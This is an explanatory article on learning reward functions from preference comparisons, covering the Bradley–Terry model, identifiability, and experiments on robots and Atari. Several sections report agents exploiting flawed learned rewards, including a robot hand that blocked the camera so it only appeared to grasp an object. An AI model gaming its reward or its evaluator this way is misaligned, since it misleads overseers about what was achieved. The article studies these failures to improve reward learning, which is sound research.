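# Learning a Task from Preference Comparisons Alone: What Comparisons of Cumulative Return Reveal About a Hidden Reward

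## The problem: learning a task from which of two behaviours is better

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a number, the reward, after every step, and the learner searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the preference-based version, the learner receives no reward and has only labels from a rater, a person or a program that looks at two stretches of behaviour and marks the better one. The usual approach assumes that these labels reflect a reward function the learner cannot see (the hidden reward). The learner fits its own function to the labels (the learned reward) and then trains on that in place of the hidden reward.

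People resort to comparisons because good reward functions are hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but it is hard to show how a machine with many joints and a non-human body should move. Recognising the better of two attempts is often much easier.

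However, each label carries very little information. Several different hidden rewards may fit the same labels, and in some cases no number of labels would distinguish between them. Whether this matters depends on what the learned reward is for.

### States, steps and returns

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup of tea from the kitchen to the study. The kitchen opens onto the hall and the dining room. The dining room opens onto the living room, which opens onto the hall, and the hall opens onto the study.

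The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the room the robot is in) and a set of actions (moving to a neighbouring room). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. Most moves in this house succeed, but because of a rug at the study door, the move from the hall to the study works nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot stays in the hall. A reward function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. Here every step has a reward of −1, and the step that brings the tea into the study earns an additional 7. The task then ends, and all further rewards are zero.

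A trajectory is a whole course of behaviour from a starting state, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The route from kitchen to hall to study takes two steps and has a return of −1 + 6 = 5. The long way, through the dining room, living room and hall, takes four steps and has a return of 3. A fragment is any finite stretch of a trajectory and may begin anywhere. The fragment from living room to hall to study has a return of 5, the same as the best complete route.

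Many analyses discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, the two routes are worth 4.4 and about 1.7. At γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the routes are worth their undiscounted totals of 5 and 3.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Because of chance, one policy can produce many trajectories. For example, a robot that heads straight for the study gets a return of 4 if it catches on the rug once. The value of a policy is therefore its expected return, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. In this house, an optimal policy takes the robot through the hall.

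### From returns to labels

To infer rewards from labels, the learner needs some assumption about how a rater turns returns into choices. Nearly all of the work in this field starts from the Bradley–Terry model. Write G(A) and G(B) for the returns of two options. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [G(A) − G(B)])).

The same statement is simpler in log-odds. If p is the probability of preferring A, the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and they equal β times the difference in returns. The two tea routes have returns of 5 and 3, a difference of 2. If β = 1, the rater picks the hall route with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, so roughly one label in eight will name the worse route. With returns of 5 and 4, the probability of picking the better route falls to 0.73, so mistakes are most common when the options are nearly equal.

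The number β, the rater's sharpness, sets how reliably the rater picks the better behaviour. At β = 0 the rater picks either behaviour with equal probability. At β = 3 the rater picks the better of the two routes more than 99 times in 100, and the error rate approaches zero as β grows.

The model is much older than reinforcement learning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a value, chance disturbs both values, and the person picks whichever comes out higher. He took the noise to be Gaussian. According to the short history in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), Zermelo proposed in 1929 that an item wins a comparison with probability proportional to its strength, and Bradley and Terry popularised that idea from 1952. Luce's choice rule of 1959 extends it to choices among more than two options. Replacing Thurstone's Gaussian noise with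 double-exponential noise gives exactly Luce's probabilities. In the older form, the strengths are positive numbers w, and player i beats player j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). Taking logarithms of the strengths gives the difference form above, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) sets out. The Elo rating in chess is a related model that uses the gap in points to predict who will win.

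Reinforcement learning researchers took up comparisons in the early 2010s. Christiano and colleagues name two groups as their closest forerunners. Akrour and colleagues asked for preferences over whole trajectories in small tasks with hand-coded features, and Wilson and colleagues tested their method on simulated labels. The options being compared now had an inner structure. A trajectory's score, unlike a chess player's single rating, is a sum over steps, and the learner has to work out how much each step contributed. This also required a new assumption, that raters judge a fragment by its return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the decisions in a fragment fall short of optimal ones.

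The model also distinguishes two kinds of information. Ordinal information is about which option is better, and cardinal information is about how much better, relative to other differences. An error-free rater gives only ordinal information. They always rank the three tea trajectories, with returns of 5, 4 and 3, in that order, and would do the same if the returns were 5, 4 and −100. A Bradley–Terry rater also gives cardinal information, through how often they make errors. With β = 1, this rater prefers the first trajectory to the second 73% of the time and the first to the third 88% of the time. Those frequencies correspond to log-odds of 1 and 2, so a learner can tell that the difference in return between the first and third trajectories is twice the difference between the first and second.

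### Fitting a reward to the labels

The learned reward is typically a neural network that takes in a step and outputs a number. For each labelled pair, the program adds up the network's numbers over each fragment and puts the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a predicted probability for the rater's choice. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.13 if the network gave the rater's choice a probability of 0.88, and 2.12 if it gave that choice only 0.12. A tie counts half towards each outcome. The sum of the penalties over all pairs is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network to make it small.

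The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches how often the rater prefers each route, so both overconfident and underconfident predictions increase it. Suppose the rater picks the hall route 88 times in 100. A network that predicts 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. One that predicts 0.99 correctly favours the hall route but still has an average loss of 0.56, because its loss is very high on the 12 occasions when the rater picks the other route. The minimum, 0.37, is at a prediction of 0.88, which the network makes when it gives the hall route a return about 2 higher than the other route's.

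Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general version. The expected loss equals a constant plus the average divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. If some assignment of scores reproduces the true probabilities, minimising the loss finds those probabilities. This guarantee covers only pairs that occur in the data, so a low loss doesn't show that predictions are accurate for pairs nobody compared. The loss also doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores, because adding 100 to every score leaves all differences, and so all predictions, unchanged.

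Many implementations set β to 1. Halving β and doubling every reward gives the same probabilities, so, as Knox and colleagues point out, the scale of the learned reward can account for β as long as the labels are not deterministic. The learner then recovers the rewards multiplied by the rater's actual β, which doesn't change which policy is best.

### When labels are enough

Labels cannot reveal a shift of all scores. The standard way to describe this kind of ambiguity is to say that a data source identifies the hidden reward up to a set of changes. This means that two rewards produce the same data exactly when one of those changes turns one reward into the other, so changes in the set never show up in the data and any other difference does. The definition assumes unlimited data, so collecting more does not remove the ambiguity.

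Some of these changes also change which behaviour is best. Suppose that raters of the tea robot only compare fragments of equal length that end no later than the delivery. If we add 2 to the reward of every step up to and including the delivery, both returns in any pair rise by the same amount, so the probability of each label stays the same. But the reward for an ordinary step changes from −1 to +1. With γ = 0.9, shuttling between kitchen and hall for ever now has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is more than any route that delivers the tea. Under the original reward, its return is −10. The labels fit both rewards equally well, but training on the altered one produces a robot that never delivers the tea.

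Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this reasoning into a general test. They treat the data source as a function f from a hidden reward to the data it would generate, and the goal as a function g from a reward to whatever the user wants to compute from it. The data source is sufficient for the goal if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for all rewards R₁ and R₂, meaning that all rewards that fit the data give the same answer. One pair of rewards that fit the same data but give different answers, like the two in the tea example, is enough to fail the test. Processing the labels further cannot fix this, because anything computed from the data will also be the same for both rewards.

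Recent work follows the same order. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) first characterises the rewards that produce the same distribution of comparisons, then examines which guarantees hold despite this ambiguity. *UBP2* (2026), a planning method for preference-based learning, treats the learned reward only as a proxy from the same class as the hidden one.

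The answer depends heavily on g, and four goals matter in practice. The easiest is to predict further labels of the same kind. With unlimited data this succeeds by definition, because a reward that fits the labels also predicts them. But it is a weak achievement, as the shuttling robot shows.

Most users want an optimal policy. For this, the learned reward has to make the same actions optimal in each state as the hidden reward does, but it can be wrong in nearly every other way. It can even predict the labels poorly. For example, doubling every reward would raise the predicted probability in the tea example from 0.88 to 0.98 without changing the best route.

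Ranking all policies correctly requires knowing more about the reward than finding the best policy does. Skalse and colleagues argue that the full ranking matters in practice because real training algorithms often stop short of the optimum, and the order among suboptimal policies then decides what the user gets. If a baby is asleep in the living room and the reward deducts 20 for entering, the hall route is still the best, but the long route drops from second place to about −16, below the −10 of shuttling forever. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such pairs of rewards, with the same optimal policies but different rankings, exist in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. It also shows that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by any combination of a positive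 scale factor, potential shaping (state-dependent amounts that cancel along a trajectory), and moving reward among the possible next states of an action so that its expected reward stays the same.

The hardest goal is to recover a reward that still works after the environment has changed. That last freedom, moving reward among next states, causes the difficulty. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a robot that tries to go right lands to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might pay 1 for each of these landings. Another might pay −1 for the clean step and 2 for each slip, which also averages (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. The two rewards are equivalent for every policy on the slippery grid, but if the floor is dry, the first rewards going right and the second penalises it. The example concerns learning from an agent's behaviour and does not carry over directly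 to comparisons, because a rater who sees where each step lands could tell the two rewards apart. It still shows that a reward can rank policies perfectly in one environment and wrongly in another.

The test is strict because it considers every conceivable reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that narrowing the candidates can only reduce ambiguity, so a data source that fails in general may pass once the designers know something about the task. For example, if they know that walking about with a cup of tea never earns anything, they can rule out the reward function that produced the shuttling robot. The test is also lenient, because it assumes unlimited data and labels that arise just as the learner supposes. Skalse and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations, since real datasets are small and real raters do not follow a formula. Passing therefore shows only that the data source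 contains enough information under these assumptions.

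## Robots and Atari games trained from comparisons of short video clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on standard benchmarks, withholding each task's known reward function during training and then using it to score the results. The raters, mostly contractors who knew nothing about the method, compared clips one to two seconds long. Between half an hour and five hours of their time was enough to teach most of the tasks. Later experiments showed that a learned reward can produce good play and still be badly wrong.

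### The training loop

Three processes run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the return under the current learned reward. The second picks pairs of fragments from the resulting behaviour and shows them to a rater as video clips. The third refits the reward network to the labels collected so far. As the reward changes, so does the policy's behaviour, which produces new kinds of clips to compare. The first labels compare clips of an untrained policy, and later labels are collected less and less often as training goes on.

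The program trains three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the labels, and averages their outputs to get the learned reward. To choose pairs for the rater, it draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and keeps those on which the three networks' predictions differ most. The aim is to have the rater compare clips whose ranking is still uncertain given the existing labels. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

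The rater can pick one of the clips, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". A tie trains the network to assign both clips the same return, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell". The experimenters asked raters to choose the clip in which better things happen and ignore how the player got into its situation.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of an error approaches zero as the difference in return grows. But people sometimes press the wrong key even on an easy pair, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability p, the prediction becomes 0.9p + 0.05, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. Suppose the learned returns of two clips differ by 10 and the rater picks the worse one. Under the plain model, the penalty would be about 10, so a single mistake could change the learned reward a lot.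 Allowing for random answers reduces the penalty to about 3.

A constant added to every step misled the tea robot only because its task ended on delivery. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings so that they wouldn't reveal the task. They penalized a robot for falling over, where the standard task would have ended, and gave the Atari agents no signal when a life or a game ended. The change also makes an added constant harmless, since every policy now collects it equally often.

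### Scores against training on the hidden reward

For comparison, the experimenters ran the same loop with a simulated rater, a program that always picks the clip with the higher hidden return. They also trained policies directly on the hidden reward.

The eight robot tasks included making a legged figure run and making a jointed arm reach a point. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the hidden reward in all eight, although its results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 simulated labels, it did slightly better than training on the hidden reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes progress easier to find. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they clearly beat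 simulated ones, apparently because the raters had been asked to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated labels were enough to match or nearly match training on the game's score. With simulated labels, agents approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout. In most games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the score with a comparable algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the score, but the raters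 rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

These results show that the approach works, but they are weak evidence of how well it works. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the experimenters rated the clips. But the approach clearly saves labels. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, about half a per cent of the 50 million steps the agent took.

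The method also taught behaviour for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. The post also describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping.

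In one control experiment, Christiano and colleagues fitted a second reward network to the exact hidden return of each clip instead of to comparisons. Exact returns contain strictly more information than comparisons, yet on the robot tasks the network trained on comparisons did much better, probably because returns vary so widely in size that they are hard to fit. In the Atari games, where the experimenters had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of data was consistently better.

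### Good play from a reward that fails when reused

When people label clips throughout training, they can correct a fault in the learned reward soon after the policy starts to exploit it, because the exploit shows up in the next clips. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting all the labels at the start of training instead, and the results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The policy was maximising a learned reward that captured only part of the hidden one.

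A sharper test of a learned reward is to freeze it after a successful run and train a new agent on it from scratch. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports this test for nine games. If the reward had captured the task, the new agent should have learned more easily than the original, whose reward kept changing during training. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its return under the learned reward climbed while its actual score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen rewards, so they concluded that fresh labels during training were an effective protection in Atari.

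McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied retraining more closely on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each run used 2,000 comparisons, with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. They varied only how long the original agent practised between batches of labels, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. More practice made the original agent better and the newly trained agents worse. The likely reason, McKinney and colleagues hypothesise, is that a well-practised agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward network gets few examples of the progression from bad running to good that a new agent has to go through. The effect did not appear in a small grid world.

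In another grid world, where the agent should stay in one of two rooms, the original agents rarely visited the other room. The labels therefore hardly constrained the reward there, and a single network sometimes gave that room high values by accident. Some new agents pursued those high values and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks evened out these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so no one could have told from their performance which learned rewards were safe to reuse.

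A user who only wants a policy for one fixed environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues point out that the method is then a way of learning a policy, with the reward as a training aid.

A learned reward can be wrong and still produce good behaviour, so inspecting it directly can be misleading. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) fitted networks to the hidden reward's actual values, an easier problem than learning from comparisons. In one grid world, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block. The network learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which is equivalent when there is only one block and the agent hides it by standing on it. With two blocks, the outputs were wrong nearly everywhere, yet policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the hidden reward. If the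 world had contained an object that erased the goal blocks, an agent trained on the same learned reward would have gone straight to it.

Michaud and colleagues also found that a reward network for Seaquest relied mostly on the score display in the corner of the screen. Christiano and colleagues had blacked out the score to prevent this, as had Ibarz and colleagues. In most real tasks, nobody knows in advance which part of the picture to cover.

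### Accurate predictions and poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran the most systematic study of the problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They chose simulated tasks with known rewards. In the three main tasks, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target (Reacher), a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon, and a robot arm scratches an itch on a patient's arm. To get varied behaviour, they replaced some, all or none of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They compared every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 error-free labels, and tested the learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. Then they froze the reward and trained a policy on it.

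In the table, the first number in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for a policy trained on the hidden reward.

| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Return under the learned reward | Return under the hidden reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
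| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

The high accuracy rules out the simplest explanations, such as too little data or a network that had memorised its training pairs. The learned returns also rule out a failure in policy training. If the learned reward had been right and policy training had failed, the good policy would have had the higher learned return. In all three tasks the bad policy had the higher learned return, so policy training had worked and the learned reward was wrong.

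A one-dimensional version of the feeding task shows how this happens. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is d centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The hidden reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. Nearly all the trajectories approach from the front, where −|d| equals d, so a network that outputs d predicts the labels just as well. But 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the hidden reward is −10 and the learned reward is +10, so the trained policy pushes the spoon towards the patient's head and past it. In Reacher, fast joint movement happened to go with high reward slightly more often than not in the training data, and the policy folded the arm and spun it at speeds that appeared nowhere in the comparisons.

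This fails the test from the previous section, because two rewards fit the same data but lead to different behaviour. The choice of trajectories caused the failure. Labels on a few trajectories with the spoon behind the head would have distinguished d from −|d|, but more labels on approaches from the front would not have. Coverage usually refers to the states a good policy would visit, and the data included plenty of those because some trajectories came from the undisturbed expert. But the data lacked the particular kind of bad behaviour that the learned reward would later encourage.

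A test set drawn from the same trajectories has the same gap, so some models with more than 99% test accuracy still produced poor policies. More data of the same kind raised success in the feeding task from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but made almost no difference in the scratching task.

Tien and colleagues then varied the reward network's inputs. The hidden reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. Removing these irrelevant inputs improved the policy drastically, and the policy did worse the more of them remained. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the hidden reward does depend on.

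Leaving out inputs that the reward network needed did even more harm. In a separate run of the feeding task, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the network's inputs included what happened to the food, and 4.0% of the time when they did not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the hidden reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without receiving information about the food, so a good policy can do without information that the reward network needs. The network needed it because the labels depended on the food, and without it the network had to fit those labels using its other inputs.

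Larger reward networks did not reliably improve performance. Performance rose steadily with network size only in the feeding task with the full set of comparisons. In Reacher, it first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. To find out why, the experimenters used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences of scale and potential shaping. A larger network was closer to the hidden reward than a smaller one on the kind of behaviour in the comparisons (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the states that policies reached during training (0.71 against 0.60). The extra capacity improved the fit to the hidden reward only where there were labels. Errors in the labels also worsened the results.

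A reward network sometimes fails to combine its inputs correctly even when it has all the ones it needs. A successful scratch requires contact with the right spot, limited force, and movement since the last contact. The reward network did not learn this rule when given more data or made larger, even after the experimenters removed the irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply once they added one input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

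HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned reward rated the expert at least about as highly as the policy trained on that reward, so the failure came mostly from policy training. The hidden reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. This result is compatible with the retraining failures that McKinney and colleagues found on a version of the same robot, because their comparisons came from an improving agent and were concentrated at high rewards, while Tien and colleagues deliberately mixed expert and random behaviour.

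The findings on fresh labels are harder to reconcile. Tien and colleagues also tried a loop like that of Christiano and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, they compared ten new trajectories from the current policy with each other and with the old ones. The policies remained poor even though the test error stayed very low. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and a longer run or a better choice of pairs might have produced better policies. Still, the protection that Ibarz and colleagues saw from fresh labels in Atari evidently does not extend to every task.

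The reward models used to train chatbots have the same weakness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes how they can come to reward the length or style of an answer. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) discusses robot planners that exploit rewards learned from human preferences.

### Adding the rater's reasons

When several reasons could explain a rater's preference, the rater could be asked for the right one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) attaches a short sentence to each label, such as "the cube is larger". Its method, ReCouPLe, uses the sentence to decide which part of the learned reward may explain the label.

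A network turns each trajectory into a vector φ, and a fixed language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The learned return is the inner product φ·θ. The method splits φ into a part along ψ, the reason part, and a remainder at right angles to it, which splits the return in the same way. Training then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the reason part alone. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the remainders. Suppose trajectory A is preferred and scores 3 for the reason part and 4 for the remainder, while trajectory B scores 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only the 3 and the 1, and the stricter version adds a penalty of (4 − 0)² = 16 for the remainders. If the remainder depended on colour, training reduces that influence. A further term prevents the reason part from making up the whole reward.

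The main test used a simulated robot arm and two cubes. The arm had to handle the larger cube, which during training always had the same colour within a task: red for picking and pulling, blue for pushing and placing. A reward for "red" therefore fitted every label in the picking task as well as a reward for "larger" did. The experimenters then swapped the colours and counted how often the learned reward still gave the preferred trajectory the higher return. These are the results when the network saw camera images:

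| Task, colours swapped | Labels only, one task | Labels only, four tasks together | Labels and reasons, four tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

An accuracy of 5.3% is far below chance, which means the network had learned to rely on colour and so picked the wrong cube almost every time. Training on four tasks together helped even without reasons, presumably because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others.

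The gains were smaller and less even when the network received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. With two tasks, reasons raised accuracy for picking from 60.0% to 82.0%. With four tasks, it rose only from 70.7% to 77.3%, and accuracy for pulling fell from 90.7% to 86.0%. The looser version of the method, in which the reason part only has to outweigh the remainder, barely improved on labels alone in the two-task test. It did better on tasks where raters had several different reasons, raising accuracy from 36.7% to 79.3% in one test with a misleading background colour.

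Reasons also made additional labels more useful. In the two-task test, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy for picking from 57.3% to 69.3% without reasons and from 73.3% to 91.3% with them. Not every label needs a reason, since accuracy was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the pairs had one.

On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, reward accuracy under changed conditions had a correlation of 0.92 with the success of the resulting policies. This makes it a much better guide than the ordinary test accuracy that misled the experimenters in the feeding task. But a designer must suspect that colour is the problem before building the colour-swapped test.

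All the reasons in these experiments came from programs with access to the true cause of each preference. In the cube tasks, every label carried the same correct sentence. Replacing it with 16 paraphrases did not hurt the results and slightly improved those of the stricter version, so the exact wording seems to matter little. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect, and they have not yet tested the method on a physical robot. A person who likes a trajectory without knowing why, or who gives a plausible but wrong reason, would make the learned reward less accurate.

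## Unlimited comparisons with known noise: what is recovered and what is not

The robot that pushed its spoon past the patient's mouth had learned from comparisons that left out a whole kind of behaviour, and more varied comparisons would have exposed the fault. But some ambiguity about the reward remains even if raters compare every pair of behaviours an unlimited number of times. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness β that the learner knows.

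The paper considers tasks with finitely many states and actions and a known discount factor γ below 1. Trajectories are infinite, so a task that ends is represented by a final state that the agent cannot leave and in which every later reward is zero. The learner sees unlimited comparisons of every pair of options, so it knows the exact probability of each label.

Comparisons of whole trajectories from an initial state determine the reward only up to potential shaping, which moves reward between the steps of a trajectory, and do not determine the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach. Comparisons of fragments of every length determine the exact reward of every step that can occur.

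### From label frequencies to returns

The Bradley–Terry formula turns returns into label probabilities, and the learner can run it backwards. If the rater prefers A to B with probability p, then

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p)).

If the rater picks A 88% of the time, A's return is 2 higher with β = 1 but only 1 higher with β = 2, because a less noisy rater needs a smaller difference to be equally reliable. The same step appears as a lemma in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026).

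To recover returns from pairwise comparisons, the learner picks one trajectory as a reference and works out how far every other trajectory's return is above or below the reference's. This gives all the returns up to one unknown constant, the return of the reference.

This recovery depends heavily on unlimited data. If β = 1 and two returns differ by 10, the rater picks the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the learner has to measure that rate. Comparing trajectories with intermediate returns and adding up the differences makes this easier. The rater's errors also have to follow the assumed model exactly. A rater who never errs reveals only the order of the returns, and if β varies from pair to pair, error rates no longer determine the differences in return.

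### Moving reward between steps

A trajectory's return is the sum of its step rewards, and many sets of step rewards have the same sum. Suppose a robot can reach a goal from its start by two routes of two steps each, and rewards are not discounted. Route 1 goes through a corridor and gives rewards of 0 and then 5, while Route 2 goes through a garden and gives rewards of 2 and then 1.

Suppose each state has a number Φ, called its potential. We change the reward of each step by adding the potential of the state the step leads to and subtracting the potential of the state it leaves. Let Φ be 4 in the corridor, −1 in the garden, and 0 at the start and the goal.

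| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, original reward | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Route 1, shaped reward | 0 + 4 − 0 = 4 | 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 | 5 |
| Route 2, original reward | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Route 2, shaped reward | 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 3 |

The totals stay at 5 and 3, so with β = 1 the rater picks Route 1 in 88% of comparisons under either reward. No number of whole-route comparisons can distinguish the two rewards. But the shaped reward reverses the order of the two routes' last steps. A rater who sees only those steps picks the one from Route 1 in 98% of comparisons under the original reward and 27% under the shaped one.

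This example has four unknown step rewards, and comparing the routes gives the learner only one number, the difference of 2 between their returns. Three numbers remain free, and they are the potentials of the corridor, the garden and the start. A potential of k at the start takes k off the first step of both routes, which lowers both returns by k and leaves their difference unchanged. Knowing the exact returns of 5 and 3 would fix the start's potential at 0 but leave the other two free. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons lose only one number relative to exact returns, however many trajectories there are.

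With discounting, shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each step. The step at time t counts towards the return with weight γᵗ, so the shaping contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) at that step. The first term cancels against the second term of the following step. After n steps, all that is left is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

As the trajectory goes on, γⁿ shrinks to zero, so the return of the whole trajectory changes by −Φ(s₀). If every starting state has the same potential k, all returns fall by k and no label probability changes. If two starting states had different potentials, comparisons between trajectories from the two states would reveal the difference. Without discounting, γⁿ stays at 1, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀) alone only if the task ends in a state whose potential is 0, as in the example.

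### Why nothing else stays hidden

Whole-trajectory comparisons cannot detect potential-based shaping, but they detect every other change to the reward on steps the agent can reach. The proof constructs the potential explicitly.

Suppose two rewards, R and R′, produce the same label probabilities. Then for every trajectory from a starting state, the return under R exceeds the return under R′ by the same constant k. Pick any state s that the agent can reach, and a path of n steps from a starting state to s. Let the return of this path be g under R and g′ under R′. Whatever happens after s adds γⁿ times the return of the continuation. Subtracting the path's return from the total and dividing by γⁿ shows that the continuation's return under R exceeds its return under R′ by

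(k − g + g′) / γⁿ.

The continuation does not appear in this expression, so the excess is the same whatever happens after s. We call this excess Φ(s). At a starting state the path is empty, so g and g′ are 0 and Φ(s) is k. At the end of the task all further returns are 0, so Φ is 0.

The reward of a step from s to s′ is the return of a continuation that begins with that step, minus γ times the return of what follows. Going from R to R′ lowers the first return by Φ(s) and the second by Φ(s′), so the step's reward changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. Steps that appear in no trajectory from a starting state play no part in the argument, so their rewards can be anything.

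The proof needs comparisons between different starting states. If raters only compare trajectories that begin in the same state, each starting state can have its own constant added to its returns. This happens when people compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

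If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined. Researchers sometimes fix it by convention. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), for example, scales the reward used to simulate labels so that the mean preference probability is 0.9. The scale matters when a designer adds the learned reward to another term, such as a hand-written penalty for using energy.

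Prior knowledge can remove much of the ambiguity left by potential shaping. Suppose the designer knows that the reward depends only on the state and the action. When transitions are random, this rules out many shaped rewards, because they also depend on the next state. In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so every potential remains allowed, as Skalse and colleagues point out.

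A stronger assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of p known features, such as distance covered and energy used. Under this assumption, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that p + 1 suitable trajectories are enough to identify the reward up to a constant factor. These trajectories provide p independent differences in return, one for each unknown weight. In practice, people usually don't know whether the reward has this form or which trajectories are suitable, so real datasets need far more comparisons.

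### Why shaping does not change the best policy

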